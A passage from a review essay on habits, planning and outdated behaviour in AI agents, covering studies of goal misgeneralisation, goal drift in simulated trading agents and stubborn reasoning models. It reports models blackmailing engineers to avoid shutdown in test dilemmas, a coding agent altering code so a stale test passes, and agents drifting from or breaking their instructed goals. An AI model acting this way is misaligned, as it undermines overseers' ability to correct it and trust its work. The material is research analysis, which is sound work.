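But a strong tendency to repair tests could also shape the reasoning. The agent might not mention the option of leaving the test alone, or might write a justification for the repair it was already likely to make. This fits Morris's idea that people can learn habits of thought. Written reasoning allows an agent to plan but doesn't guarantee that it will, and an agent that writes no reasoning is not necessarily acting from habit.

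### Language models on the two-step task

In a 2023 paper, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz used psychological experiments to test GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. According to *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026), GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a text version of a choice task.

*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 language models, all since superseded, on the two-step task and six other experiments. Larger models tended to behave more like planners. All the commercial models that could do the two-step task well were at least as model-based as the average person, and GPT-4 was far more so.

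The researchers also asked five models to reason before choosing. Telling them to break the problem into steps raised their model-based scores by about 65 percent, and telling them to step back and identify the relevant principles raised the scores by about 119 percent. If a person's score rose like this after a prompt, we would suspect that they could already plan but hadn't been doing so. The same may be true of these models, although the prompts could also have helped them understand the game. The models may also have read about the two-step task during training, which would let them reproduce a planner's choices from descriptions.

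*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) reported signs of model-free learning in the language model Llama 3 70B. The model played a simplified two-step game in which each choice always led to the same place, and it improved with experience although its weights did not change. Its choices fitted a model-free learner better than one that considered only immediate rewards. A rule that repeated past choices fitted worse than chance, so there was no sign of a value-free habit in these short games.

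Demircan and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders, networks that break down another network's activity into simpler features. They found a feature that partly tracked a model-free learner's prediction errors (correlation 0.58). The model did worse at the game when they switched this feature off.

This evidence is useful because it links an internal signal to behaviour, but it does not rule out planning. The game had no rare transitions, so it could not separate planning from model-free learning in the usual way, and the researchers did not include a planner among the explanations they compared. Llama was trained to predict text, yet its activity within a session contained something like a reward prediction error, which shows that the training method reveals little about the kind of learning that follows.

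Researchers have also given the two-step task to more recent models, mainly to test how well they match people. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychological experiments. Its developers presented it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition, partly because it could predict human choices in the task. Da Pelo and colleagues gave the task to general-purpose models without this training, along with a file describing how the game's rewards worked.

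The general-purpose models did nearly as well. Centaur's score corresponds to giving each choice people actually made a probability of about 60 percent, compared with about 58 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and slightly less for GPT-5.1. A psychological model that mixes planning with cached values reached about 54 percent, and guessing would give 50. The comparison is approximate because the researchers estimated the general-purpose models' probabilities from repeated answers, whereas Centaur's developers read them directly from the model.

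This is why they object to treating a match with human choices as evidence of a shared process. The same objection applies to any attempt to infer habits or plans from choices alone. These results are also weak evidence of how much the newer models plan, because people are only partly model-based in this game, and a machine that planned perfectly would match them badly.

### Behaviour and internal states together

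Examining an agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour is more informative than testing its behaviour alone. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did both in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, using GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and moved one square at a time towards a goal.

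The model chose the best move 97 percent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 percent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on recognizing particular maps. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal.

The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its wrong moves were towards the key. In another test, the grid had two equally short routes, and the model took the one with a useless key 67 percent of the time. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grid without the key.

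Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions. If so, the detours resemble a habit, because a familiar object triggered an action that did not help. But the detours do not establish this, since the model might instead have made a mistaken plan, reasoning that a key must be there for a purpose.

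Probes of the model's activity recovered a rough map of the grid. On average, 58 percent of its wrong moves would have been correct if that map had been accurate, so many apparent failures to pursue the goal may have been errors in representing the grid. However, the map did not fully account for the model's moves, which generally matched the best route on the real grid more closely than the best route on the map.

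The probes also detected traces of plans. Before the model wrote any reasoning, they predicted its next move 42 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and its next five moves exactly 7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.1 percent for guessing. After the reasoning, they predicted the next move more accurately, but they predicted the next five moves and recovered the map less accurately. Reasoning seems to have prepared the model for its immediate action while weakening the longer plan that the probes could recover.

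Arghal and colleagues could not show that these maps and plans controlled the model's behaviour. Changing a single layer's activity at the places where the probes had read it did not alter the model's choices. The choices changed only when the researchers altered all layers at once, and only at certain points in the text. The evidence for planning is therefore weaker for this language model than for the Sokoban player, whose behaviour changed when researchers altered its plans.

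### Which agents are hybrid

AlphaZero and MuZero are the clearest hybrid agents. Their networks and searches are separate procedures, so researchers can run the network alone to isolate its learned responses, or vary the length of the search to see when it changes the agent's choice. They can't remove the network without changing the planner, because the search uses the network to propose moves and evaluate positions.

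Language-model agents can be called hybrid when they sometimes respond directly and sometimes compare the consequences of different actions before choosing. A few also use a separate planner. For example, a coding agent might test several changes in a copy of the program and keep the best one. Developers can switch this procedure off, as they can with AlphaZero's search, although the changes it tests still come from the language model.

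The model-based and model-free parts are harder to separate when all the planning happens inside the language model. Developers can compare the model's choices with and without written reasoning, but it may still plan internally when it writes nothing, as the Sokoban player did. When it does write out its reasoning, it may be following a learned routine or adopting whatever aim the recent text suggests. The comparison therefore measures the effect of written reasoning, which is not the same as the model-based weight, w.

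It is unclear whether the Sokoban player and the networks trained by Wang and colleagues are hybrids. Both learned through model-free training, but nobody has shown that either contains two kinds of control that compete for the same choice. A single process might look more like planning when it has more time or information. To establish that such a network is hybrid, researchers would have to find the activity that carries each kind of control and silence one without disabling the other. Behaviour alone cannot establish this because the same action may come from a goal, a habit or both, as *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) points out.

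## Outdated behaviour stored in an agent's weights

An AI model can carry a tendency in its weights, the parameters that training adjusts, or in its context, the text of the current session. A tendency in the context disappears when the session ends, but one in the weights persists across sessions until someone retrains the model. To study outdated behaviour in the weights, researchers usually train an agent in one kind of situation, then change something so that the trained behaviour becomes wrong. Many of these experiments use agents that learn simple games by trial and error.

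### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned a reward only for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents still avoided the hazards but generally ran past it to the end of the level. The researchers call it *goal misgeneralisation* when an agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

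The Sunday driver makes a similar mistake but still wants groceries, whereas the CoinRun agents don't seem to have had the goal of getting the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained them with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method of training by reward. A PPO agent has an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward and helps train the actor. The critic gave much higher values to the end of a level than to anywhere else, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. Training probably never instilled the goal of getting the coin, because going right had always earned exactly the same reward and was probably easier to learn. There is no sign that the agents had this goal and a habit overrode it.

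The actor's behaviour did not fully match the critic's values either. In one test, the researchers let agents walk through the wall at the end of the level. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, where the coin used to be, yet the agents carried on through the wall all 114 times they reached it. This part of the behaviour is closer to a habit, because an actor of this kind has learned tendencies to act that can persist where the agent's own value estimates no longer support them.

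In another game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was carrying.

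*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a similar game with 3 keys and 10 chests on most levels. An agent that values keys for their own sake does nearly as well on these levels as one that values only chests. It may collect keys too early, but it still opens chests. The difference becomes obvious only on levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, where the first agent makes long detours.

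Collecting useless keys may be an example of intrinsification, in which a means becomes an end. That would require the agent to have pursued only chests before it began to pursue keys, and Langosco and colleagues' results can't show whether it did because they tested agents after training. If it didn't, its goal never changed, and this is another case of training that failed to instil the intended goal.

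### When further training does not help

More training does not always correct wrong behaviour in an agent's weights. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run, updating its networks once for every step the robot took. They trained a second copy the same way, except that after its first 100 steps they updated its networks 100,000 times on those steps alone. Almost a million steps later, the second copy had still not recovered.

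One agent performed poorly because it updated nine times per step. To test whether bad data was to blame, the researchers gave the agent's recorded experience to a fresh network, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. The agent had therefore collected the data it needed, but its own network could not learn from it.

To remedy this, Nikishin and colleagues periodically erased part of the network, usually the last few layers, while keeping the record of past experience. On a set of 26 Atari games, this raised one method's typical score from 0.38 to 0.48. Emptying the record as well made performance much worse. They suggest that the record works as a kind of model of the world, so a reset would discard the agent's behaviour but keep its knowledge.

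Researchers initially attributed the problem to overfitting, in which a network fits its early data so closely that it does badly on later data. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that researchers have since turned to causes they can measure inside the network, such as neurons that no longer respond to any input and weights that have grown very large.

These agents did not drift, because their goal stayed the same and their early behaviour had never served it well. But the finding matters for agents whose goals do change. In the coffee example, a model-free learner stops pressing the useless button after a predictable number of unrewarded presses. A network that has lost some of its ability to learn could take far longer to stop, even with a correct reward and plenty of evidence.

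### Addiction in the game of Snake

In Snake, a player steers a growing snake around a grid and loses if it hits a wall or its own body. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) added a "drug" to the usual seeds in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. A seed earns a reward of r and makes the snake one cell longer. A drug earns k times as much but adds u cells, which makes the rest of the game harder.

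Let V be the value of the agent's situation after eating a seed, and let the situation after eating a drug be worth V/l, where l is greater than 1. With future rewards discounted by γ, the agent prefers the drug if

kr + γV/l > r + γV

V can't be larger than the reward for filling the whole board with seeds, which is r(n² − L) for an n-by-n grid and a snake that starts L cells long. The agent is therefore certain to prefer the drug if

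(k − 1)/γ > n² − L

The drug is a bad choice in the long run only if k/u is also below 1, so that each cell of added length earns less than it would from seeds.

The strongest drug in the experiments had k = 6 and u = 8, on an 8-by-8 grid with L = 4 and γ = 0.9. These settings fail the first condition by a wide margin, since 5/0.9 is about 5.6 and n² − L is 60, although Behzadan and colleagues describe them as meeting both conditions. Meeting the first would require k, and therefore u, to be above 55, so a single drug would almost fill the board. An agent could still become addicted below that threshold, because the condition is sufficient for addiction but not necessary.

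The experiments give only weak evidence that the agents became addicted. Agents that played with drugs scored lower than agents for which the drug did nothing. They also ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference was not significant. The drug in this game is also only a large reward and doesn't produce the permanent prediction error in Redish's model.

### Removing the cause

*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) used a larger set of simulations to study what happens to a bad pattern of behaviour when its cause goes away. Prasad ran 1,375 simulations of PPO agents moving around small worlds, most of them grids. Changing one feature of the reward, or how steeply the agent discounted the future, produced seven patterns of behaviour that Prasad named after psychological disorders.

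To produce addiction, Prasad added a tile that gave a bonus on every visit. Agents ignored it when the bonus was 0.02, spent half their time on it at 0.05 and about three quarters at 0.1. Compulsive checking was harder to produce. Penalising the agent for being uncertain made it check less, because the penalty rewarded decisiveness. A fixed bonus for returning to a checkpoint either had no effect or made the agent loop endlessly. A bonus that halved with each return produced a moderate amount of checking, which increased with the size of the bonus.

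Prasad then continued training the most severely affected agents, five with the cause still in place and five without it.

| Pattern | What Prasad measured | Cause kept | Cause removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mania | Deaths from running into hazards | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Checking | Rate of checking | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Addiction | Time on the drug tile | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Depression | Share of actions that moved forward | 0.00 | 0.20 |
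| Anxiety | Choice of a valuable goal near a hazard | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Post-traumatic stress | Choice of a short route that used to give shocks | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Impulsivity | Choice of a larger, later reward | 0.11 | 0.00 |

Mania, checking and addiction disappeared completely, but the other four patterns mostly stayed. For example, depressed agents moved forward in 20 percent of their actions, compared with 81 percent for healthy agents.

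Prasad attributes the difference to what the agents could learn. An addicted agent goes straight back to the drug tile and learns that it no longer gives a reward. An anxious agent avoids the hazard and collects a smaller reward elsewhere, so it never learns that the penalty for going near has gone. Rewarding anxious agents for reaching the feared goal did not help, because they never went there. Penalising the safe route and gradually reducing that penalty to zero did help. Anxious agents then chose the feared goal 93 percent of the time, and traumatised agents took the short route 90 percent of the time.

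Prasad calls the lasting patterns self-reinforcing habits, but the experiment doesn't show that they are habits in the sense used here, because an agent that still believes a route is dangerous has good reason to avoid it. The patterns that disappeared are more informative because they behaved as cached values should when feedback is accurate, whereas a value-free habit would have grown stronger with every visit to the empty tile.

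The names of the patterns can mislead. Prasad's checking agents sought a reward rather than trying to prevent harm. The anxious agents are closer to people with OCD in that respect, and their behaviour was the kind that lasted. Prasad offers the patterns as computational analogies, not as equivalents of disorders. The figures are also rough, because each group had only five agents. One fully recovered agent and four unchanged ones would produce the average of 0.20 that Prasad reports for anxiety, along with its very wide margin of error.

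The result suggests that when an AI agent's reward is corrected, the risk depends on whether its old behaviour exposes it to evidence of the change. A fund program that kept buying polluting companies would soon learn that doing so no longer earned a reward, but one that had learned never to buy low-emission stocks might not discover that buying them was now rewarded.

### Same situation, different goal

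Unlike the agents in these games, a language-model agent can be told that its goal has changed. It receives its goal as text, so researchers can change only the goal and see whether the agent's choice changes too.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, did this with small language models playing ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as cleaning a bowl and putting it in a cabinet. They first gave a model with about 3 billion parameters ordinary imitation training on 16,247 steps from successful games. This training pairs each situation with one goal and one correct next action, so the model can do well by learning which action usually follows which situation, while making little use of the goal.

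The researchers tested this with 812 pairs of goals from games the model had not seen. The two goals in a pair shared the same house state, action history and list of options, but no action was useful for both. The model solved a pair only if it preferred a useful action under each goal. Choosing at random would solve 0.3 percent of the pairs, and the trained model solved 19.5 percent. More than half of its mistakes were what Guo and colleagues call habitual errors, in which it picked an action that would have been right for the other goal.

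The model's internal activity seems to have contained information about what its actions would do. Probes on this activity could predict the results of an action before it happened, such as whether an object would end up clean or hot. The probes were at least 97 percent accurate even when the same action led to different results on different occasions, and they worked just as well on the model before any training on the game. Like the volunteers who knew the structure of the two-step task but ignored it, the model often did not use this information.

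The remedy was to train on several goals in the same situation. Take an agent on a shopping site's checkout page. If its goal is to buy now, it should place the order, and if its goal is to change the selection, it should go back to the cart. The researchers tried out the available actions from each situation, had a larger language model judge which ones helped with each goal, and trained the agent to rank those above the others. The main part of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

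loss = −log(sum of eʳ over useful actions / sum of eʳ over all ranked actions)

where r is a score based on how likely the model is to write that action. Suppose eʳ is 0.6 for placing the order and 0.2 for going back. The loss is 0.29 when the goal is to buy and 1.39 when the goal is to change the selection, or 1.67 in total. A model that ignores the goal gives the same scores both times, so the best it can do is to score the actions equally, for a total of 1.39. A model that uses the goal can bring the total close to 0. If every example had the goal of buying now, ignoring the goal would work perfectly well.

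The researchers compared the full method with two partial versions. One used the same kind of ranking but only the original goals, repeated to match the full method's number of updates. The other used several goals per situation but trained the model to imitate the useful actions, without ranking them above the tempting wrong ones.

| Training after the first stage | Unseen games won | Goal pairs solved | Habitual errors, as a share of decisions |
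|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Ranking, original goals | 85.9% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Imitation, several goals | 84.3% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| Ranking, several goals | 91.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% |

Ranking with only the original goals made the model much better at the game but hardly better at choosing according to the goal. The model made fewer habitual errors, but other mistakes must have replaced them, because it was still right in 55.4 percent of single decisions. Most of the improvement on the pairs came from training on several goals, but even the best version failed more than half of them.

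An error that looks like a habit may have another cause. The history in each pair came from a game played for one particular goal, and the model may have inferred that goal from the earlier actions and pursued it instead of the stated one. That would be goal-directed behaviour, though towards the wrong goal. All the models compared had also already had the imitation training, so the comparisons don't show how much of the problem that training created.

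### Familiar solutions to altered problems

The ALFWorld models chose actions without writing out any reasoning, but models that reason first can also give their usual response when it no longer fits. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on 164 mathematics problems and puzzles, each a familiar problem changed to need a different solution. One well-known puzzle asks how quickly a pair of breeding rabbits multiplies. In the altered version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. One model decided that this must mean temporarily infertile and solved the original puzzle. Another puzzle included a statement that it was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic problem about moving discs between pegs, and a model treated the statement as a typing error.

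Jang and colleagues measured how often a model answered correctly when the start of its reasoning showed that it had understood the altered conditions. This separates overriding an instruction from misreading it. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without extended reasoning. It understood the puzzles in 96 percent of attempts with extended reasoning and 84 percent without. But when it had understood them, it answered correctly only 38 percent of the time with extended reasoning, compared with 74 percent without.

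The same weights produced both figures, so the difference must arise in the reasoning itself. Jang and colleagues also found that reasoning models' text tended to increasingly resemble the solution to the original problem as it went on, which fits Morris's idea of habits of thought.

Not every model showed the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on the puzzles with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all those in the study. Assuming a typing error can also be a sensible guess about what a user meant. Telling Qwen3-32B that the problem contained no errors, or that it should follow the instructions exactly, raised its score on one set of altered mathematics problems from 33 percent to 45 percent at best, so this assumption probably explains some of the failures but not most of them. Cutting the reasoning short raised the score to 54 percent but lowered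 the score on the unaltered problems from 75 to 31 percent.

More reasoning therefore can't reliably replace more planning in an entrenched agent. If the reasoning has itself become routine, reasoning for longer gives the agent more chances to return to its old solution.

### Training that improves how agents hold goals

Reward training can also make an agent less likely to fall back on outdated behaviour. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained a large open-weight model on 363 office tasks, such as combining information from spreadsheets, files and calendars. The model first imitated another model's successful attempts, then learned from rewards based mainly on how many of a task's requirements it met. None of the tasks involved software engineering, but the trained model solved 26.3 percent of the problems in a demanding programming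 test, up from 20.5 percent.

One of those problems resembles the example of the coding agent that should leave a test failing. The model was told to change how a program handled certain characters, but an existing test still checked for the old behaviour. The original model restored that behaviour to make the test pass. After the office training, the model identified the test as out of date. In a scheduling task, the original model noted that only second-level courses were allowed, then chose a first-level one while fixing a different problem. Mehta and colleagues describe the improvement as keeping the main goal stable during local repairs.

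These examples are encouraging but are weak evidence of how common the improvement is. The researchers mostly looked at tasks that the original model failed and the trained one passed, which favours examples of improvement. They also trained only one model this way. Across 731 programming tasks, the share of attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5 to 73.3 percent. That shows more careful checking, but an agent fixated on passing tests would also run them often.

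Other research suggests that the kind of training matters as much as whether a model is trained at all. In an earlier case study, models from several companies were tested on fictional dilemmas and sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways to prevent this in older versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Training on cases like those in the test improved behaviour on the test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

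A model trained on cases like the test may have learned good behaviour as a response to that kind of situation. If so, the behaviour is habit-like in the same way as the ALFWorld model's choices, though the habit is a good one. The audits might also have covered faults missing from the test cases, which would make the poor transfer less surprising. Kutasov and colleagues were studying misconduct and did not give the models an outdated response to overcome, so their results are more relevant to how training generalises than to entrenchment.

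### Amount and variety of training

Variety in training helps when it separates the intended goal from whatever else the agent could learn instead. The CoinRun levels already varied widely in layout, but the agents still ignored the coin. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to a random place in just 2 percent of training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a similar result from spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level. Agents trained this way found coins anywhere in a level, including places where none had appeared during training.

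Guo and colleagues tested the effect of varied goals by training two versions of their model on the same 600 situations with the same number of updates. The version trained only on the original goals won 78.8 percent of unseen games, compared with 84.5 percent for the version given an alternative goal in half of its examples. Having several actions to choose from seems to protect rats from habit in a similar way.

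The effect of longer training is much less clear. Adams's rats persisted more after longer training, but few of these experiments compare brief and extended training. Prasad varied the strength of each cause. Healthy agents began to show all seven patterns within a quarter of the usual training time. But the attempts to remove the patterns started from the most severely affected agents, so they can't show whether a longer history makes a pattern harder to remove.

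Repeated training did harm in two experiments. The running robot never recovered from 100,000 updates on its first 100 steps, an extreme case that no developer would copy. Mehta and colleagues tested a more realistic case by training their model on the same office tasks a second and third time. Its choices became less varied and its performance fell. They suspect overfitting and suggest that new tasks would have helped more than repeating the old ones. Neither experiment changed the agent's goal afterwards, so the harm could have been a general loss of skill.

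The comparison closest to Adams's is the version of the ALFWorld model that was trained repeatedly to rank actions for the original goals. On the simplest reading of the habit theories, this extra practice with one goal per situation should have increased habitual errors, but they fell from 23.3 to 13.3 percent of decisions. This is only weak evidence against an effect of practice, because the extra training also changed the method from imitation to ranking, and ranking specifically discourages the mistakes the model is most inclined to make. To isolate practice, researchers would have to train copies of one agent in the same way for different lengths of time and then change the goal.

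## Outdated behaviour that builds up within a session

A language model can pick up a routine during a single session even though its weights stay fixed. At every step, the agent's software gives the model its instructions and a record of the session so far, including the model's own earlier actions. The model writes its next action as a continuation of that text, and language models are good at continuing a pattern from examples. After an agent has bought shares in polluting companies for forty quarters, the record contains forty examples of such purchases, while the instructions may contain only one sentence about when to stop.

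*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this copying in models' attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier word influences the next one. As a model wrote a response, each word drew heavily on the words at about the same position in its earlier responses, and the models paid more attention to those responses as the record grew. The researchers then limited how much of the record the models could see. Across eight tasks, such as finding a way through a maze or shopping on a website, Qwen3-8B scored 54.4 on average with the whole record and 64.9 with only the last six rounds. Its highest score was 68.9, when the software let the record grow to twelve rounds and then cut it back to the latest round. GPT-4o mini, however, did better with the whole record in the shopping task and in a household game, presumably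 because it needed information from earlier rounds.

An agent might copy its past actions because they worked, or only because they appear in its record. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) separated these two causes in six very small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When an agent's tool call fails, the software normally adds the call and the error message to the record. This made the models more likely to try the same call again, although the error message should have made them less likely to. Among four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, the increase was still 83 percent as large. Most of the effect therefore came from having the call's wording in the record, whatever its result.

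This is close to a value-free habit. Telling the models not to repeat the call did not help. Replacing the call with a description of what had gone wrong reduced the effect by 76 percent. The copying weakened as the models got larger, so the figures are a poor guide to the much larger models that run most agents.

### A fund that should change course

Arike and colleagues tested whether examples in the record can also draw an agent away from its goal. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since replaced all four. The agent traded every quarter in the simulated fund described earlier, where some stocks suited its original goal and the rest suited a competing one.

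The researchers compared each test run with a baseline run in which the agent started with no holdings and nobody pushed it towards the competing goal. If the agent spent 80 percent of its budget on suitable stocks in the baseline and 60 percent in the test, its drift score was

0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2

A second score measured drift through inaction. It was the share of the final portfolio still in unsuitable stocks, minus the same share in the baseline.

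In one version, the agent's goal was either to cut emissions or to make a profit, and it stayed the same for 30 quarters while the agent received news articles and emails from unhappy investors in favour of the other goal. When the prompt only stated the goal, every model drifted. Scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was to make a profit. Adding to the prompt that this was the agent's "one and only goal" almost eliminated the drift.

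That stronger prompt was not enough when the agent had to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions once the fund was large enough. The agent had to check the fund's size itself to see that the temporary phase was over. By then, the researchers had made sure that more than 95 percent of the portfolio was in profitable, high-emission stocks. They scored the agent over the next ten quarters.

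Drift increased with the length of the temporary phase, which lasted up to 64 quarters. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted far less. Its drift score for purchases never rose above zero in 240 runs, and it drifted only slightly, by failing to sell old holdings in the hardest conditions.

All the models drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong stocks. Haiku's purchases were almost faultless, but it kept more of its old holdings after longer temporary phases, even though the prompt included an instruction to sell high-emission stocks. Arike and colleagues suggest that the agents may share a human tendency to treat omissions differently from wrong actions. Unsold stocks are weaker evidence of a routine than wrong purchases, because an agent repeating its old actions would go on buying for profit, and Haiku had changed what it bought.

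In the runs that combined switching with pressure from investors, the researchers asked each agent at the end what its goal was. GPT-4o mini usually named a goal other than the original one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never did. We would expect an entrenched agent to name the right goal and still act on the old one. GPT-4o mini seems more to have taken up profit as its goal for the rest of the session, although its answer could also have simply continued the record.

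### Distance, examples or reasoning

A longer temporary phase puts more text between the instructions and the decision and adds more examples of profit-seeking. To separate these two effects, Arike and colleagues ran three ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of the set-up.

They first replaced the whole temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or part of a word). The agents drifted much less, except for Haiku's failure to sell. Distance from the instructions therefore explains little of the drift.

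To test whether agents match patterns in their earlier behaviour, Arike and colleagues kept the messages the agent had received but replaced its replies and actions with random strings. An agent that copied this record would write nonsense, fail to trade and get the maximum drift score. Drift did rise with the number of nonsense examples, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to be the most affected. But most of these correlations were not statistically significant, and they call the result "only suggestive evidence", although they later describe pattern-matching as the main mechanism. They were also measuring something rather different from the original drift, because an agent that copies gibberish fails to act at all, whereas the drifting agents traded competently towards the wrong goal.

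The last ablation tested whether good reasoning in the record helps an agent keep to its goal. GPT-4o mini continued from temporary phases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had completed, and Sonnet continued from GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4o mini drifted less than it had after its own record, while Sonnet made some wrong purchases, which it had never done after its own. Most of these differences were not significant either, and Sonnet still did much better than GPT-4o mini. Sonnet's record seems to have helped GPT-4o mini, but something in Sonnet's weights must have mattered too.

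### Taking over another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran the same simulation with newer models. All of them stayed at or very near zero drift during 30 quarters of pressure to abandon profit for the environment. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, gave in to the pressure.

The researchers then let the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. The instructions still set profit as the goal, but the record showed an agent buying for environmental benefit. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reasoned before acting resisted it better. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched on typically identified the right goal and then struggled to carry it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini recovered consistently.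 All the takeovers started from one GPT-4o mini record, so another record might have produced a different ranking.

Models found it harder to recover when the record they inherited included a change of goal. GPT-4o mini had to cut emissions for 32 quarters and then go back to pursuing profit, and a new model replaced it ten quarters after the switch. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within another ten quarters. Most of the others named the right goal and put each quarter's new money into profitable stocks, but kept the old environmental holdings. Arike and colleagues had found the same failure to sell.

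Some of this apparent drift may have come from an ambiguity in the original prompt, which told agents to use their whole budget without making clear that this included the stocks they already held. When Menon and colleagues clarified this, GPT-5 mini went from recovering imperfectly to recovering consistently. The other models changed little, so the ambiguity can't explain all of their unsold stocks. Those models had the goal and instructions to sell, which makes them better candidates for entrenchment than GPT-4o mini.

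### Reversing the goal

In another experiment, each model continued its own record. After it had pursued profit for 15 quarters, the researchers changed the goal to cutting emissions by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the record. They did not add a message announcing the change. In a separate test, they left the system prompt unchanged and had the user ask for the opposite goal.

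| Model | System prompt rewritten | User contradicts the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Switched reliably | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with or without reasoning | Switched reliably | Mostly followed the user |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning | Usually switched | Followed the system prompt more often than without reasoning |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning | Consistently failed to switch | Mostly followed the user |
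| Qwen3-235B | Consistently failed to switch | Followed the system prompt more than any model except the two GPT-5 models |

The two columns do not match. Qwen3-235B usually prioritized the system prompt over the user's request, but it ignored the rewritten prompt after 15 quarters of doing something else. So its failure doesn't seem to come from giving system prompts too little weight in general.

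In almost every run, the model pursued either profit or lower emissions throughout. This fits a model that takes its goal from whichever part of the text seems most authoritative, and does not look much like a habit that interferes with only some choices. The situation was also misleading. As far as the model could tell, its instructions had always said to cut emissions, yet it had done the reverse for 15 quarters and nobody had complained. A person who found such a record might conclude that someone had approved the exception. An announcement would have removed this doubt, but the experiment did not include one.

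Reasoning protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 here, but after a model inherited a goal switch, reasoning helped Gemini 2.5 Flash and not Claude Sonnet 4.5. The setting also matters. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation of a hospital emergency room, where models were instructed to put insured patients first but were pressured to go by medical need. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift there after taking over a record that already contained drift. Sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, and there are no old holdings to sell.

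Some departures from instructions have little to do with the session's record. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* reports that three coding agents broke rules in their system prompts more often when the rules conflicted with values such as security and privacy, which the models had presumably acquired in training. Accumulated context and pressure from comments in the code added to the effect. Researchers can mistake an agent's resistance to a rule from the start for drift unless they also test the opposite rule.

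### Tools that silently stop working

When an agent's goal is changed, it is unclear what the agent now wants. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) avoided this problem by keeping the goal constant and changing which actions worked. The design draws on the card-sorting test described earlier, in which the rule changes without warning.

The agent had to schedule meetings using three groups of tools for finding a free time, which differed only in name and description. Only one group worked at any moment, and the others returned a failure without details. The first group worked for 15 turns, then the second worked until turn 40. Ye then continued the session in three versions. In one, the first group started working again. In another, the third group started working for the first time. In the last, nothing changed. After turn 65, Ye split each version in three again.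 The versions without a change are no-shift controls, which show how the agent would have behaved if the same group had kept working.

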